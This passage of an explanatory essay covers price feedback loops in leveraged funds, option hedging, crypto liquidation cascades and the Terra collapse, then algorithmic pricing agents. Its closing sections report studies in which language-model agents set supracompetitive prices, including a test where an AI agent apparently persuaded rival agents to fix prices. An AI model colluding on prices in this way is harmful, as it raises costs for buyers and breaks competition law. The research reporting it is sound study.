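Guido Baltussen and three co-authors found that futures prices tended to continue the day's move shortly before the close mainly on days when option dealers had negative gamma. Alpha Architect's *Hedging Demand and Market Intraday Momentum* explains that dealers with negative gamma have to buy as prices rise and sell as they fall.

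*The Role of Leveraged ETFs and Option Market Imbalances* (Barbon, Beckmeyer and colleagues, 2021) is a more direct study, using data from five exchanges that identify who took each side of the option trades. It compares option hedging with the rebalancing of 72 leveraged funds between 2012 and 2019. On 13 December 2012, Tesla shares had fallen 6.6% by 3:30 p.m. Dealers had positive gamma, so their hedging required them to buy about as much stock as trades in an average last half hour. The price then rose 2.1% before the close. On 24 October 2018, Apple shares had fallen 2.2% by 3:30 p.m. Dealers' gamma was close to zero, and leveraged funds had to sell. Apple fell another 1.2%.

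Across the whole sample, more than 80% of the effect of dealers' hedging had disappeared by the next morning's opening, compared with a third of the effect of leveraged funds. Such quick price reversals suggest temporary pressure from trades rather than news about the companies.

Individual cases like Tesla's are weaker evidence than they look. Baltussen, Da and Soebhag (2025) found in *End-of-Day Reversal* that individual shares commonly reverse in the last 30 minutes of trading, mostly because shares that have fallen during the day attract buying. Gamma hedging could not explain this pattern. A late rebound in a fallen share may therefore have nothing to do with option dealers, even on a day when they were buying.

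### Volatility targeting

A volatility-targeting fund tries to keep the swings in its own value steady. It holds less of an asset when prices become more volatile:

Exposure = assets × target volatility/measured volatility

If a fund targets volatility of 10% a year and measured volatility is 10%, it invests all its assets. If measured volatility doubles to 20%, the fund halves its exposure.

Volatility usually increases when shares fall, so in practice the fund tends to sell into falling markets and then buy back as markets calm down. However, the rule does not depend directly on whether prices rise or fall. A sudden large rise also increases measured volatility and makes the fund sell, which damps the rise.

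BloombergQuint's *The Day The Vix Doubled* notes that such funds grew during the calm years before February 2018 and people often blame them for market stress, "fairly or unfairly". How much they sell is open to dispute because it depends on settings that outsiders rarely see.

Suppose a share index has moved by 1% every day and then falls by 4% in one day. A fund that held $10 billion in shares now holds $9.6 billion. If it measures volatility over the last 20 days, its estimate rises by 32% and it sells about $2.3 billion. If it uses the last 60 days, the estimate rises by 12% and it sells about $1 billion. The fund may also spread the sale over a week, so that it sells less on the day of the shock.

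A fund with a borrowing limit may not have to sell when volatility rises. If measured volatility is 6%, the 10% target implies an exposure of 167% of assets, but a fund limited to 150% stays at 150%. It doesn't need to sell until measured volatility passes 6.7%. An estimate of selling that applies one formula to the combined assets of all such funds can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more, and will usually be too high if many funds are at their limits.

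### Do other traders absorb the flows?

If everyone can predict that leveraged funds will sell at 4 p.m., traders have a good reason to buy then at slightly below the usual price and sell the next morning. Competition among these traders should reduce the discount until the funds' sales hardly move the market.

The evidence partly supports this. In the 2021 version of their paper, Barbon and colleagues wrote that the effect of leveraged funds had stayed constant. The 2022 revision, *Liquidity Provision to Leveraged ETFs and Equity Options Rebalancing Flows*, concludes that it had decreased over time because the flows attracted more traders to take the other side. The effect of dealers' hedging persisted. Dealers can choose when to trade, which makes their flows harder to predict. This agrees with Gennotte and Leland's argument that hidden hedging is more dangerous.

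Investors can also reduce how much the funds must sell by adding cash. When the index falls by 1%, the $10 billion triple-leveraged fund has $9.7 billion of assets and $29.7 billion of exposure. If investors add $0.2 billion in cash, assets rise to $9.9 billion. The exposure is then exactly three times assets, so the fund has nothing to sell. Ivanov and Lenkey (2018), in *Do leveraged ETFs really amplify late-day returns and volatility?*, found that such investor flows substantially reduced rebalancing by US funds between 2006 and 2014, even in periods of severe stress.

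Something similar may have happened in Korea. By late July 2026, Samsung and SK hynix had fallen by more than 30% from their peaks. A fund that doubles the daily return would have lost at least 51% over such a fall, but the funds' combined assets were down only 44%, to 9.92 trillion won. If the assets and the share prices peaked at about the same time, investors must have put in more money than they took out. This new money would have reduced the funds' sales, but that effect depends on investors continuing to buy as their losses grow. If they withdraw money instead, the funds have to sell more than the formula implies.

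Absorption fails when the flow exceeds what the other traders can afford to hold. Suppose they will buy up to $1 billion from the triple-leveraged fund at the current price. After a 1% fall, the fund sells $0.6 billion and they buy all of it, so there is no feedback. After a 5% fall, the fund first has to sell $3 billion. The traders buy $1 billion, and the other $2 billion pushes the price down, which makes the fund sell more. With the earlier price impact of 0.5% per $1 billion, the fall grows from 5% to about 6.4%. A study of ordinary days would find almost no effect in this market and would badly underestimate the feedback after a large fall.

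Predictability can also attract traders who make the funds' orders larger. A trader who expects the funds to buy at 4:08 can buy at 3:30 and sell to them later. The amount the funds need rises with the price, so early buying increases their demand, as in the VIX futures of February 2018. If the amount were fixed, early buying would mostly spread the price rise over a longer period. The early buyers' profit depends on the funds having to buy at whatever price the market reaches. Traders who might have sold to the funds at a lower price risk large losses if the price keeps rising, and few will take that risk when a small group of funds needs a large share of all the contracts.

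## Forced liquidation and crypto collateral that depends on its own price

Leveraged funds and option dealers follow their own formulas when they sell after a price fall, while borrowers sell because their lenders demand it. A forced liquidation is the automatic sale of a borrower's position once the value of its collateral falls below a set level. In crypto markets, programs carry out the whole procedure. In some cases, the collateral was a coin whose value depended on the system it was supposed to secure.

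### The loss spiral and the margin spiral

*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) describes two loops that begin when traders who use borrowed money lose some of their capital. In the loss spiral, the traders sell part of their holdings, which lowers the price and causes further losses on the rest. In the margin spiral, the swing in prices leads lenders to demand a larger margin. The same capital then supports a smaller position, so the traders sell again.

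Suppose a fund buys 100 shares at $100 with $1,000 of its own money and $9,000 of loans, and the lender requires a margin of 10%. The price then falls by 2%, so the shares are worth $9,800 and the fund has $800 left after subtracting the loans. That supports a position of only $8,000, so the fund sells $1,800 of shares.

That sale and those of similar funds lower the price by another 1%. The fund loses $80 and has $720 left. With a 10% margin it would have to sell another $720 of shares. But the lender raises the margin to 12% because the price is now moving so much, so $720 supports only $6,000 of shares, and the fund has to sell $1,920. A fall of about 3% has made the fund sell more than a third of its original position.

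Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that margins can rise when lenders cannot tell a temporary lack of buyers from bad news. A lender who knew the lack was temporary could safely lower the margin, because the price would probably rebound. In October 1987, the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. By the end of trading on 19 October, 13 of the New York Stock Exchange's market-making units had no money left to buy with.

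Their formula for the fall in price translates into a loop gain, which is the capital that a $1 drop uses up divided by the capital it frees. The drop uses up capital because the traders lose money on their holdings and may have to post more margin on each share. It frees capital because other investors buy some of the traders' shares, which releases the margin on those shares.

If other investors buy 10 shares for each $1 drop in price and the margin is $10 a share, selling them those shares frees $100. Traders who hold 50 shares lose $50 on the same drop, so the gain is 50/100, or 0.5, and the total fall is twice the initial shock. If lenders also raise the margin by 60 cents a share for each $1 drop, the traders need another $30. The gain rises to 0.8 and the total fall to five times the shock. Higher margins alone would give a gain of 0.3 and a fall of only 1.43 times the shock, so the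 two spirals together push the price down much further than their separate effects would suggest.

Liquidity can also vanish suddenly. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical examples, an asset worth $120 can trade either at $120 or at about $94. Both prices are stable because low prices come with high margins, which keep buyers away. After traders lose $150 of capital, only the low price is possible.

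### What crypto markets automate

A bank that raises a margin usually has to contact the borrower and wait. A lending program on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers maintain, works through these steps at any hour:

1. A price feed, called an oracle, reports the market price of the collateral.
2. The program compares each loan with its collateral. A common threshold is 150%, or $150 of collateral for every $100 of debt.
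3. If a loan falls below the threshold, other people's programs may repay some of the debt and take collateral in return, either at a discount or through an auction. Their profit is typically 5% to 13%, according to Klages-Mundt and Minca (2019), in *(In)Stability for the Blockchain*.
4. These programs often sell the collateral, which can lower the price that the oracle reports next.

In *While Stability Lasts* (2020), the same two researchers give the amount of debt that a partial liquidation must repay. If β is the threshold, here 1.5:

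repayment = (β × debt − collateral)/(β − 1)

A borrower who owes $100 against $140 of ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has to sell $20 of the ether and repay $20 of the loan to bring the collateral back to 150% of the debt. That leaves $120 of ether against $80 of debt.

For a loan at the threshold β, a 1% fall in the collateral's price forces the sale of 1%/(β − 1) of the collateral. That is 2% with a threshold of 150% and 10% with a threshold of 110%. Requiring less spare collateral therefore makes borrowers sell more after each small fall, which raises the loop gain.

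Most crypto traders who want leverage use perpetual futures instead of loans. A perpetual future is a contract that tracks the price of an asset and never expires. Traders put up margin rather than the full price. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep the contract's price close to the asset's, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains. Daily trading in perpetuals regularly exceeds $100 billion, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026).

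Suppose a trader buys $10,000 of bitcoin perpetuals with a margin of $1,000. A 10% fall would use up the whole margin, so the exchange liquidates the position earlier. If it requires the remaining margin to be at least 5% of the position's value, it takes over after a fall of about 5.3% and sells the position in its order book. It then has to find buyers before the price is 10% below the trader's entry price.

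In a fast crash, the exchange may not close the position before the loss exceeds the collateral. If the price has already fallen by 15%, the trader has lost $1,500 but put up only $1,000. Somebody on the other side of the contract has gained $1,500, so the exchange is $500 short. Exchanges usually keep a reserve for such gaps. When the reserve is not enough, they use auto-deleveraging, which closes winning positions at a price the losers' collateral can cover. Here the exchange would close the winner's contract at 10% below the starting price and pay $1,000 instead of $1,500.

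Auto-deleveraging weakens the feedback loop because the exchange cancels two opposite positions against each other without sending an order to the order book. However, the trader on the profitable side loses a position they may have been relying on. If they were using it to hedge bitcoin they own, that bitcoin is now unhedged during a crash, and they may decide to sell it.

### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

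MakerDAO ran a lending program on Ethereum. Borrowers locked ether in vaults and created Dai, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar). They had to return the Dai to get their ether back.

On 12 March 2020, during the first panic over the pandemic, ether lost about half its value. So many people were using the Ethereum network that transactions became slow and expensive. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that many vaults should have been liquidated at an ether price of about $100, but the price feed lagged while ether fell to about $88.

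The auctions then failed for lack of bidders. Many of the programs that normally bid for collateral could not get their bids through or could not pay the fees. According to ForkLog, a crypto news site, some of the remaining programs won up to 50 ether at a time almost for free, in a total of 1,462 auctions. The data firm Glassnode calculated in *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* that the winners took more than $8 million of ether in total.

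In *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020*, MakerDAO put the shortfall at more than 5.4 million Dai, and other estimates range from about $4 million to $6 million. MakerDAO covered the shortfall by issuing more of its own token, MKR, at the expense of existing holders. Vault owners who had lost all their collateral received no compensation.

The price of Dai rose even though the system behind it was in trouble. Borrowers who wanted to escape liquidation needed Dai to repay their loans, and their buying pushed the price about 10% above a dollar. It stayed more than 2% above a dollar for weeks.

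Klages-Mundt and Minca described this loop in 2019 and called it a deleveraging spiral. In their example, a single borrower has issued about 100 coins against 1.8 ether, and the public always wants to hold $100 worth of the coin. The collateral threshold is 150%.

| Ether price | Coins in circulation | Price of the coin | Ether left as collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85 | 100.6 | $0.99 | 1.80 |
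| $83 | 97.5 | $1.03 | 1.76 |
| $82 | 93.4 | $1.07 | 1.71 |
| $81 | 88.8 | $1.13 | 1.64 |

Each time ether falls, the borrower has to sell some of it to buy back coins. Fewer coins are then left for the same $100 of demand, so the next ones cost more. At an ether price of $81, the borrower has bought back 11.8 coins, compared with the 10.1 that would have been enough if the coin had stayed at $1. The borrower's sales would also push down the price of ether and make the spiral worse, but the example leaves this out.

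### 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, crypto prices plunged after tariff news. Reports at the time put forced liquidations across all exchanges at roughly $19 billion. Garcia Seuma (2026) describes this in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* as the largest one-day total recorded for perpetuals. The exact size is uncertain because large exchanges do not publish every liquidation. Binance no longer provides its detailed liquidation files for any date, according to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

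One explanation of the crash concerns how Binance priced collateral. Its customers could back their positions with USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, and Binance valued that collateral at the price in its own market. During the crash, USDe traded well below a dollar there but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere.

Suppose a trader holds $10,000 of bitcoin perpetuals, backed by 1,000 USDe, and the exchange requires collateral worth 5% of the position's current value. Bitcoin falls by 3%, which costs the trader $300 and lowers the requirement to $485. With USDe at $1, the trader has $700 left, which is enough. If USDe trades at 70 cents on that exchange, the trader has only $400 left, and the exchange liquidates the position. If it also sells the trader's USDe in its own market, the local price drops further and brings other customers with USDe collateral closer to liquidation. Garcia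 Seuma cites a report by the data firm Amberdata that Binance reimbursed users $283 million.

This shows that local prices did harm, but not that they started the crash. On Hyperliquid, an exchange whose trades are all public, about 88% of the forced selling that Garcia Seuma measured took place between 20:50 and 21:20 UTC. If USDe lost its dollar peg on Binance only towards the end of that half-hour or later, the crash caused its fall, which then made the damage worse. Garcia Seuma's two papers differ in emphasis. The first calls the event a "collateral-depeg cascade", and the second attributes it to an outside shock.

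*Slippage-at-Risk* attributes the crash to thin order books and says it was predictable. It reports that Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, which left a deficit of $304.5 million. Auto-deleveraging then took $704.6 million from winning traders, 2.3 times the deficit. The paper calls this an eightfold excess, which does not follow from its own figures. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) reports that the exchange closed $2.05 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging that day.

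Garcia Seuma's results weigh against the claim that the crash was predictable. If a high loop gain made crashes severe, the gain calculated beforehand from leverage and price impact should have indicated how far each price would fall, but it did not in tests on well over 100 price falls. However, total leverage does not show the prices at which liquidations will start, which matter here as much as they do for clusters of stop-loss orders. Garcia Seuma did not test the effect of those prices.

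### How strong was the loop on Hyperliquid?

Garcia Seuma also estimated a loop gain of about 0.1 to 0.2 during the crash itself. In the worst half-hour, each 1% fall in the bitcoin price forced about $59 million of sales, and sales of that size lowered the price by about 0.2%. A second estimate comes from dividing the $733 million of forced sales that reached the order book after 20:50 by the $644 million in the first half-hour. The ratio is 1.14, which corresponds to a gain of 0.12.

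These numbers are probably too low. The first estimate uses a price impact only a third as large as the previous day's, although trading had become much more expensive. With the previous day's figure, the gain would be about 0.59. The second estimate treats all sales in the first half-hour as the initial shock, although liquidation programs can trigger each other within seconds. If half of the $644 million was a reaction to earlier sales, the gain was about 0.56. A third estimate, based on the timing of forced sales, fell during the crash, but it uses one-minute counts and would miss sales that triggered others within the same minute.

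Even the higher figures are below 1, plausibly because of Hyperliquid's backstop, a reserve that takes over failing positions without selling them in the order book. The backstop absorbed 63% of the forced selling. At 21:19, the worst minute, the exchange liquidated $641 million of positions, but only $64 million of that reached the order book. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a backstop will have a higher gain. Researchers could check this if those exchanges released their data.

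The gain for the whole market can be high even when the gain on each exchange is low, as Garcia Seuma acknowledges. Exchanges share a price, so a forced sale on one can trigger liquidations on all of them. Suppose there are five equal exchanges and each dollar of forced selling on any one triggers 15 cents of forced selling on each of the five. Someone who studies only one exchange would find a gain of 0.15 and an amplification factor of 1.18, but for the whole market the gain is 0.75 and the amplification factor is 4.

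### Terra's promise of a dollar's worth of Luna

Ether would still be worth something if Dai disappeared. The Terra blockchain had no such independent collateral for its stablecoin, UST, which it backed with Luna, a coin Terra could create at will.

Anyone could exchange one UST for $1 worth of newly issued Luna, or $1 worth of Luna for one UST. If UST traded at 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for $1 of Luna and sell the Luna for a profit of 2 cents. Each trade removed one UST from circulation, which was supposed to lift UST's price back to a dollar. But it also put new Luna on the market. *What Drives the (In)stability of a Stablecoin?* (2023) explains how this could create a feedback loop, in which new coins lower the price of Luna and the next UST is then exchanged for even more of them.

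| Price of Luna | New Luna for 1 million UST |
|---|---|
| $100 | 10,000 |
| $10 | 100,000 |
| $1 | 1 million |
| 1 cent | 100 million |

Exchanging UST for Luna dilutes existing Luna holders more when the total value of all Luna is lower. Exchanging $1 billion of UST increases the number of Luna coins by 2.5% if that total is $40 billion, and by 50% if it is $2 billion.

At their peaks, Luna was worth more than $40 billion and UST about $18 billion, according to *Stablecoins* (2025). The $40 billion was Luna's price multiplied by the number of coins, not money set aside, so UST's apparent backing of more than twice its value was unreliable. UST holders could get $18 billion out only if other people paid $18 billion for new Luna. Those people would have to want Luna just as everyone was leaving UST, although much of Luna's value came from the expectation that people would use UST.

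### May 2022

UST slipped to 99 cents on 8 May 2022. On 10 May, the foundation that supported Terra sold bitcoin from its reserves to restore the price, and on 13 May Terra temporarily halted its blockchain, according to the timeline in *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024). *Emergency Management and Recovery of Luna Classic* (2022) reports that the foundation spent more than $3 billion of bitcoin, but UST fell to 13 cents within four days. Luna, which had peaked at about $116 according to *The Reign of Terra*, dropped to $1.30 and then to almost nothing.

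Terra's program created trillions of Luna during the collapse. A rough calculation shows how this was possible. At $116 each, $40 billion of Luna is about 345 million coins. Suppose Luna's total value falls to $1 billion and stays there. Each $10 million of UST that holders exchange for Luna then increases the number of coins by 1%. After a thousand such exchanges, or $10 billion in all, there are about 21,000 times as many coins, or more than 7 trillion.

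Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023), in *Anatomy of a Run*, used blockchain records to trace who left UST first. A few large holders changed their positions on 7 May, and other large traders followed. Wealthier and more sophisticated investors got out earlier and lost much less than poorer ones. Investors could all see each other's transactions on the blockchain, which sped up the run.

Much of the UST was deposited in Anchor, a lending program that promised high interest, and the run centred there. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse, which wiped out $50 billion in three days, to growing concerns among investors. They consider it unlikely that a single outside manipulator caused it.

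The economist Harald Uhlig found that most UST holders waited to sell until it was rather likely that Terra would suspend the exchange into Luna. In his model, each holder sells when that likelihood passes a personal threshold, so the crash is gradual. The holders resemble Granovetter's rioters, each of whom joins once enough others have. The model also fits the blockchain records, since a few large early sellers can set off sales by a much larger number of holders who waited longer.

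Exchanging a UST for Luna also stopped yielding a full dollar. *Stablecoins* describes a study by Cho which found that changes in what holders could get for a UST helped to predict its market price. This kind of test shows which series moved first, but it doesn't establish cause. A causal link is plausible, though, because a trader who receives $1 of Luna and can sell it for only 90 cents will pay no more than 90 cents for a UST.

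### When a peg survives

Whether Terra's loop could survive a shock depended on its gain. Suppose that for each $1 fall in Luna's total value, worried holders exchange another 30 cents of UST for new Luna and sell it, and that each $1 of these sales lowers Luna's total value by $2. The gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the system survives a shock. If holders become more nervous and exchange 60 cents instead, the gain is 1.2 and nothing inside the loop stops the fall.

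For a coin with independent collateral, such as Dai, Klages-Mundt and Minca's 2019 model gives a more precise condition. The borrower can get back above the threshold only if there is some number of coins to buy back that restores the required ratio. If the public always holds the same dollar amount of the coin, this is possible when:

(collateral + demand)² ≥ 4 × β × coins × demand

If a borrower owes 100 coins, demand for the coin is $100 and the collateral threshold is 150%, the loan can be repaired only while the collateral is worth at least about $145. If the collateral drops straight from $150 to $144, no purchase of coins can repair the loan, because buying them raises their price too fast. If the borrower could always buy coins at $1, the loan would be repairable until the collateral fell to $100.

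The speed of the fall therefore matters as well as its size. In the example with 1.8 ether, the borrower survived a fall from $85 to $81 in three steps and could have survived a fourth step to $80, but could not have recovered from a single drop from $85 to $80. Borrowers in real markets would have an easier time, since many holders would gladly sell a stablecoin at $1.10, but on a congested network those holders may be unable to sell in time.

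In the same model, if demand is constant and borrowers expect ether to rise, the coin settles near a steady price as long as they stay clear of the limit. The 2020 version drops some simplifications but still requires investors to expect that the collateral will not lose value. Otherwise nobody has a reason to borrow against it, so no coins are created.

Klages-Mundt and Minca simulated 10,000 price histories of 1,000 days each, varying borrowers' attitudes to risk. Borrowers' behaviour strongly affected how much the stablecoin's price moved but had little effect on when the system failed, which depended mainly on the price of ether. Their model treats the price of the collateral as independent of what happens to the coin, so they add that it would need to be extended for coins like UST.

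### What safer designs cost

Requiring more collateral lowers the loop gain. With a threshold of 300% instead of 150%, a 1% fall forces a borrower at the limit to sell 0.5% of the collateral instead of 2%. But the borrower has to lock up $300 to borrow $100, and will often prefer a competitor that requires less. Extra collateral also gives little protection when it consists of the system's own coin, as was the case with Luna's $40 billion.

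Slower auctions spread out the sales and give bidders time to arrive. MakerDAO changed its auction settings after March 2020 for this reason. But the collateral can keep losing value while the auction runs. If $150 of ether secures $100 of debt and loses 10% an hour, it no longer covers the debt after four hours. A slow auction is therefore better if the fall is temporary but worse if it continues, and the program cannot predict which will happen.

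Fees have a similar drawback. A penalty for being liquidated encourages borrowers to keep spare collateral, but in a crisis it makes each repayment more expensive and discourages new borrowers. Klages-Mundt and Minca suggest collecting fees in good times and removing them, or even paying borrowers, during a crisis. That requires a program that can detect a crisis early enough and a fund large enough to last through it.

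Some people regard collateral whose price does not move with crypto markets as the only complete fix for the liquidation feedback loop. In March 2020, MakerDAO began accepting such collateral for its stablecoin, Dai, in the form of USDC, a stablecoin backed by dollars that a company holds. Dai's users then depend on that company and on the governments that can give it orders, which Dai's designers had wanted to avoid.

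An averaged price feed protects borrowers from a brief or local error. If four exchanges price USDe at $1 and a fifth at 65 cents, the middle value is still $1, and no one loses a position because of the fifth. Averaging over time also smooths out short dips, but it delays the response to a lasting fall. If ether falls steadily from $100 to $80 in an hour, the hourly average is $90, and a loan that should go into liquidation at $85 stays open. By the time the average catches up, the lender's collateral is worth less, and more loans pass their thresholds together. MakerDAO had deliberately delayed its price feed by an hour to give itself time to react to a manipulated price. On 12 March 2020, the low prices were real, and congestion delayed the feed further.

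## Whether more capable pricing agents end price wars

In a price war, sellers keep undercutting each other until all of them earn less. Whether a more capable agent holds back depends on whether its advantage is in speed, foresight or reasoning. A fast agent reacts to a rival's price within minutes. An agent with foresight works out how the rival will respond before changing its own price. A reasoning agent can devise a good pricing rule from a description of the market, without millions of practice rounds. Most repricers are fast but do no reasoning.

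### Speed

Faster repricing makes prices in an unstable loop run away sooner and does not stabilize them. The two booksellers' rules took about 51 rounds to raise the fly book's price from $135 to its peak of $23.7 million. That would take seven weeks at one round a day, but less than 13 hours at one round every 15 minutes.

When the rules do settle, the price they reach depends partly on how often each firm reprices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices can rise when one firm reprices more often than another. The slower firm has less reason to cut its price because it knows its rival will respond long before it can change its own price again.

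Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them early every Sunday. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The retailers probably differ in other ways, such as delivery and customer loyalty, so speed may not explain the whole gap. In a simulation fitted to the data, the differences in speed raised average prices by 5%.

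A fast firm gains much more if it also commits to its rule, leaving it unchanged for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) illustrates this with two firms that have no costs. Each firm's sales are 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. A cartel would charge $2 for both products.

| What the first firm has | Its price | Its rival's price |
|---|---|---|
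| Neither speed nor commitment | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Commitment only | $1.14 | $1.05 |
| Speed only | $1.05 | $1.14 |
| Both, at their maximum | $1.93 | $2.15 |

In the last case, the fast firm charges $1.93 as long as its rival charges $2.15, and immediately switches to its most profitable reply if the rival charges anything else. The rival earns about 0.76 whether it stays at $2.15 or makes its best possible cut, so it has no reason to cut. The fast firm earns 1.21, compared with 0.75 under ordinary competition and 1 as half of a cartel. It has to commit to charging $1.93 while the rival charges $2.15 because it could earn about 1.43 for a while by cutting to $1.38, and the rival would then have no reason to stay at $2.15.

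The fast firm's rule can raise prices even if the rival doesn't know about it. Suppose the rival tries slightly higher and lower prices and moves in whichever direction raises its profit. Two sellers who both did this would end up charging $1. Now suppose the fast firm always sets its price at about 92% of the rival's. A $1 increase would normally reduce the rival's sales by 0.75 units, but the fast firm's price also rises by 92 cents, which returns 0.46 units to the rival. The rival sees its sales fall by only 0.29 units, as if its customers hardly cared about price. It ends up charging $1.73, and the fast firm charges about $1.60.

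In simulations, Brown and MacKay found that prices converged rapidly when the rival learned in this way. There is no price war or cycle, but both prices are at least 60% above the competitive level. The result assumes that the fast firm knows demand well enough to choose the right percentage.

### Foresight

In the late 1990s, Tesauro and Kephart, the IBM researchers who trained pricebots with Q-learning, found that simulated sellers fell into repeated price wars if they chose whichever price was most profitable at the time. The researchers then had sellers predict a rival's response before setting a price, and found that even a little foresight could shrink or end the price wars.

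How far ahead a seller must look to decide against a price cut depends on how it expects its rival to respond. In Maskin and Tirole's example, a seller that cuts its price from $3 to $2 earns $8 on that move instead of $4.50. If its rival then matches the cut and both stay at $2, each earns $4 per move from then on. The seller therefore gains $3.50 once and loses 50 cents on every later move. If it considers its total profit over seven moves, including the cut itself, it will cut its price, but if it considers nine, it will not.

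Foresight can end a price war only if the sellers also expect restraint to be worthwhile. It does not help a seller that expects its rival to undercut it no matter what it does. For this reason, prices in Maskin and Tirole's model can still cycle even though the firms look infinitely far ahead.

### People with a repricing dashboard

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when they design a pricing rule themselves. They recruited participants online in December 2025 and analysed data from 966 of them, in 483 fixed pairs. Each participant built a rule using a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers.

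The two rules in a pair then competed for 50 periods. Prices were whole numbers from 2 to 10 points, the product cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller sold one unit each period. A coin toss decided ties. After the first period, the rules took turns changing their prices. Each pair played five games and could revise its rules only between games.

A rule consisted of a starting price, a reaction to winning a sale, a reaction to losing one, and an instruction for handling prices outside the limits. Each reaction could keep the old price, set a fixed price, or set a price relative to the seller's own or the rival's last price. These options allowed 67,068 rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated the expected profits for every pair of rules and found that any constant price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium. Each seller earns an average of 1 point per period at a price of 2 and 5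 points at a price of 10.

Participants saw one of six versions of the dashboard. The basic version offered no help. Others added a chatbot, ready-made rules, or a warning that aggressive undercutting could start a race to the bottom. One version recommended a starting price of 10 and had a button that filled in tit-for-tat, a rule that matches the rival's last price.

| Version of the dashboard | Average market price | Share of tit-for-tat rules |
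|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.43 | 8.1% |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 6.5% |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12.4% |
| Warning and a chatbot that repeats it | 4.15 | 6.5% |
| Warning and a menu of three rules | 4.26 | 23.3% |
| Warning and the tit-for-tat button | 5.28 | 40.0% |

All the versions with a warning raised prices significantly above those in the basic version, but the neutral chatbot did not. The tit-for-tat button raised prices most, although only 40% of the rules in that group were tit-for-tat.

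Much of the difference between the groups came from starting prices. Prices usually changed little after the first ten periods, and each extra point in the lower of a pair's two starting prices was associated with an average price about 0.57 points higher. Gentler rules also kept prices up, especially when both sellers started high.

Participants rarely invented price cycles, but in the group whose menu offered a cycling rule, about 30% of the rules were cycling rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that the resetting strategies Musolff found on Amazon may exist only because repricing companies promote them.

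The experiment shows that prices can rise without any increase in the sellers' ability. Participants were randomly assigned to the dashboards, so the warning and the button must have caused the differences. But the participants were not professional sellers, and demand in the game did not fall as prices rose, so they lost no customers by charging 10.

### Language models with the same dashboard

Hillenbrand and colleagues then gave the same task to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind most chatbots. They told each model to maximise its own average profit, and gave it the results of each game before it chose its next rule. They used Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, and two models from February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The two newer models can generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the researchers tested each with and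 without this reasoning.

Fifty pairs of identical models played in each of the five set-ups. Llama's prices were lower than those of people with the basic dashboard. GLM-5 with reasoning had the highest prices, above even those of people with the tit-for-tat button. The reasoning models mostly chose tit-for-tat rules with high starting prices, while models without reasoning chose more undercutting rules. The researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model, which gives better evidence about reasoning than comparing different models would.

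The chatbot in the human experiment also ran on Llama, which may explain why its advice did so little to raise prices. A more capable model might have had a larger effect.

A reasoning model can reach a high price much sooner than a Q-learning seller because it can choose a starting price of 10 and a price-matching rule before the first sale. A Q-learning seller may need a million rounds of trial and error.

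### When language models set prices directly

In the dashboard experiment, the models wrote rules that computers followed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let LLMs choose a new price in every round. Pairs of agents based on GPT-4 competed for 300 rounds in a simulated market and charged more than the competitive price. Small changes in the instructions had large effects on prices, and agents whose instructions led to higher prices also wrote more often in their plans about avoiding a price war.

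This matters for predictions about real shops because two owners who use the same model may word their instructions differently. An agent's mention of price wars in its plans fits the effect of the warning on human participants, but it does not prove that this concern caused the agent's prices.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, several LLM agents run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They order stock, set prices and can email each other. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, had persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices.

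The agents in Vending-Bench Arena ended price competition by open agreement, which would be illegal for real shops in most countries. Repricers and the models in the dashboard experiment could not send messages, only respond to prices, so the vending test is weak evidence about feedback between pricing rules. It does suggest that an agent with more ways to act may look for a way out of a price war that a pricing rule could not use.

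### Stable prices and low prices are separate goals

Two tit-for-tat pricing rules that both start at 10 keep charging 10, and two undercutting rules end up charging 2 and stay there. Both markets are stable, but buyers pay five times as much in the first.

Unstable prices are not necessarily lower on average. Hillenbrand and colleagues found a small number of equilibria in which one seller repeatedly resets its price and the other takes a larger share of the profit. In one of them, the sellers earn 1.95 and 3.17 points per period. Since they together sell one unit per period and have no costs, the average price is the sum, 5.12 points. Buyers would pay almost as much in this cycle as they did in the tit-for-tat group, where prices were much steadier.

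The stability of two matching rules is also fragile. If each seller copies the other's price, the loop gain is exactly 1, so a disturbance neither grows nor fades. Suppose both sellers charge 10 and a data error makes one charge 6. The other matches it, and both stay at 6 after the error is gone, because neither rule raises the price unless the other seller does so first. An anchor in either rule would return the price to a fixed level, as it would have for the fly book.

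A seller who wants to end a price war can check whether prices stop falling, but a buyer who wants low prices needs to compare them with costs or with what sellers would charge in a competitive market.

### Sellers that also buy advertising

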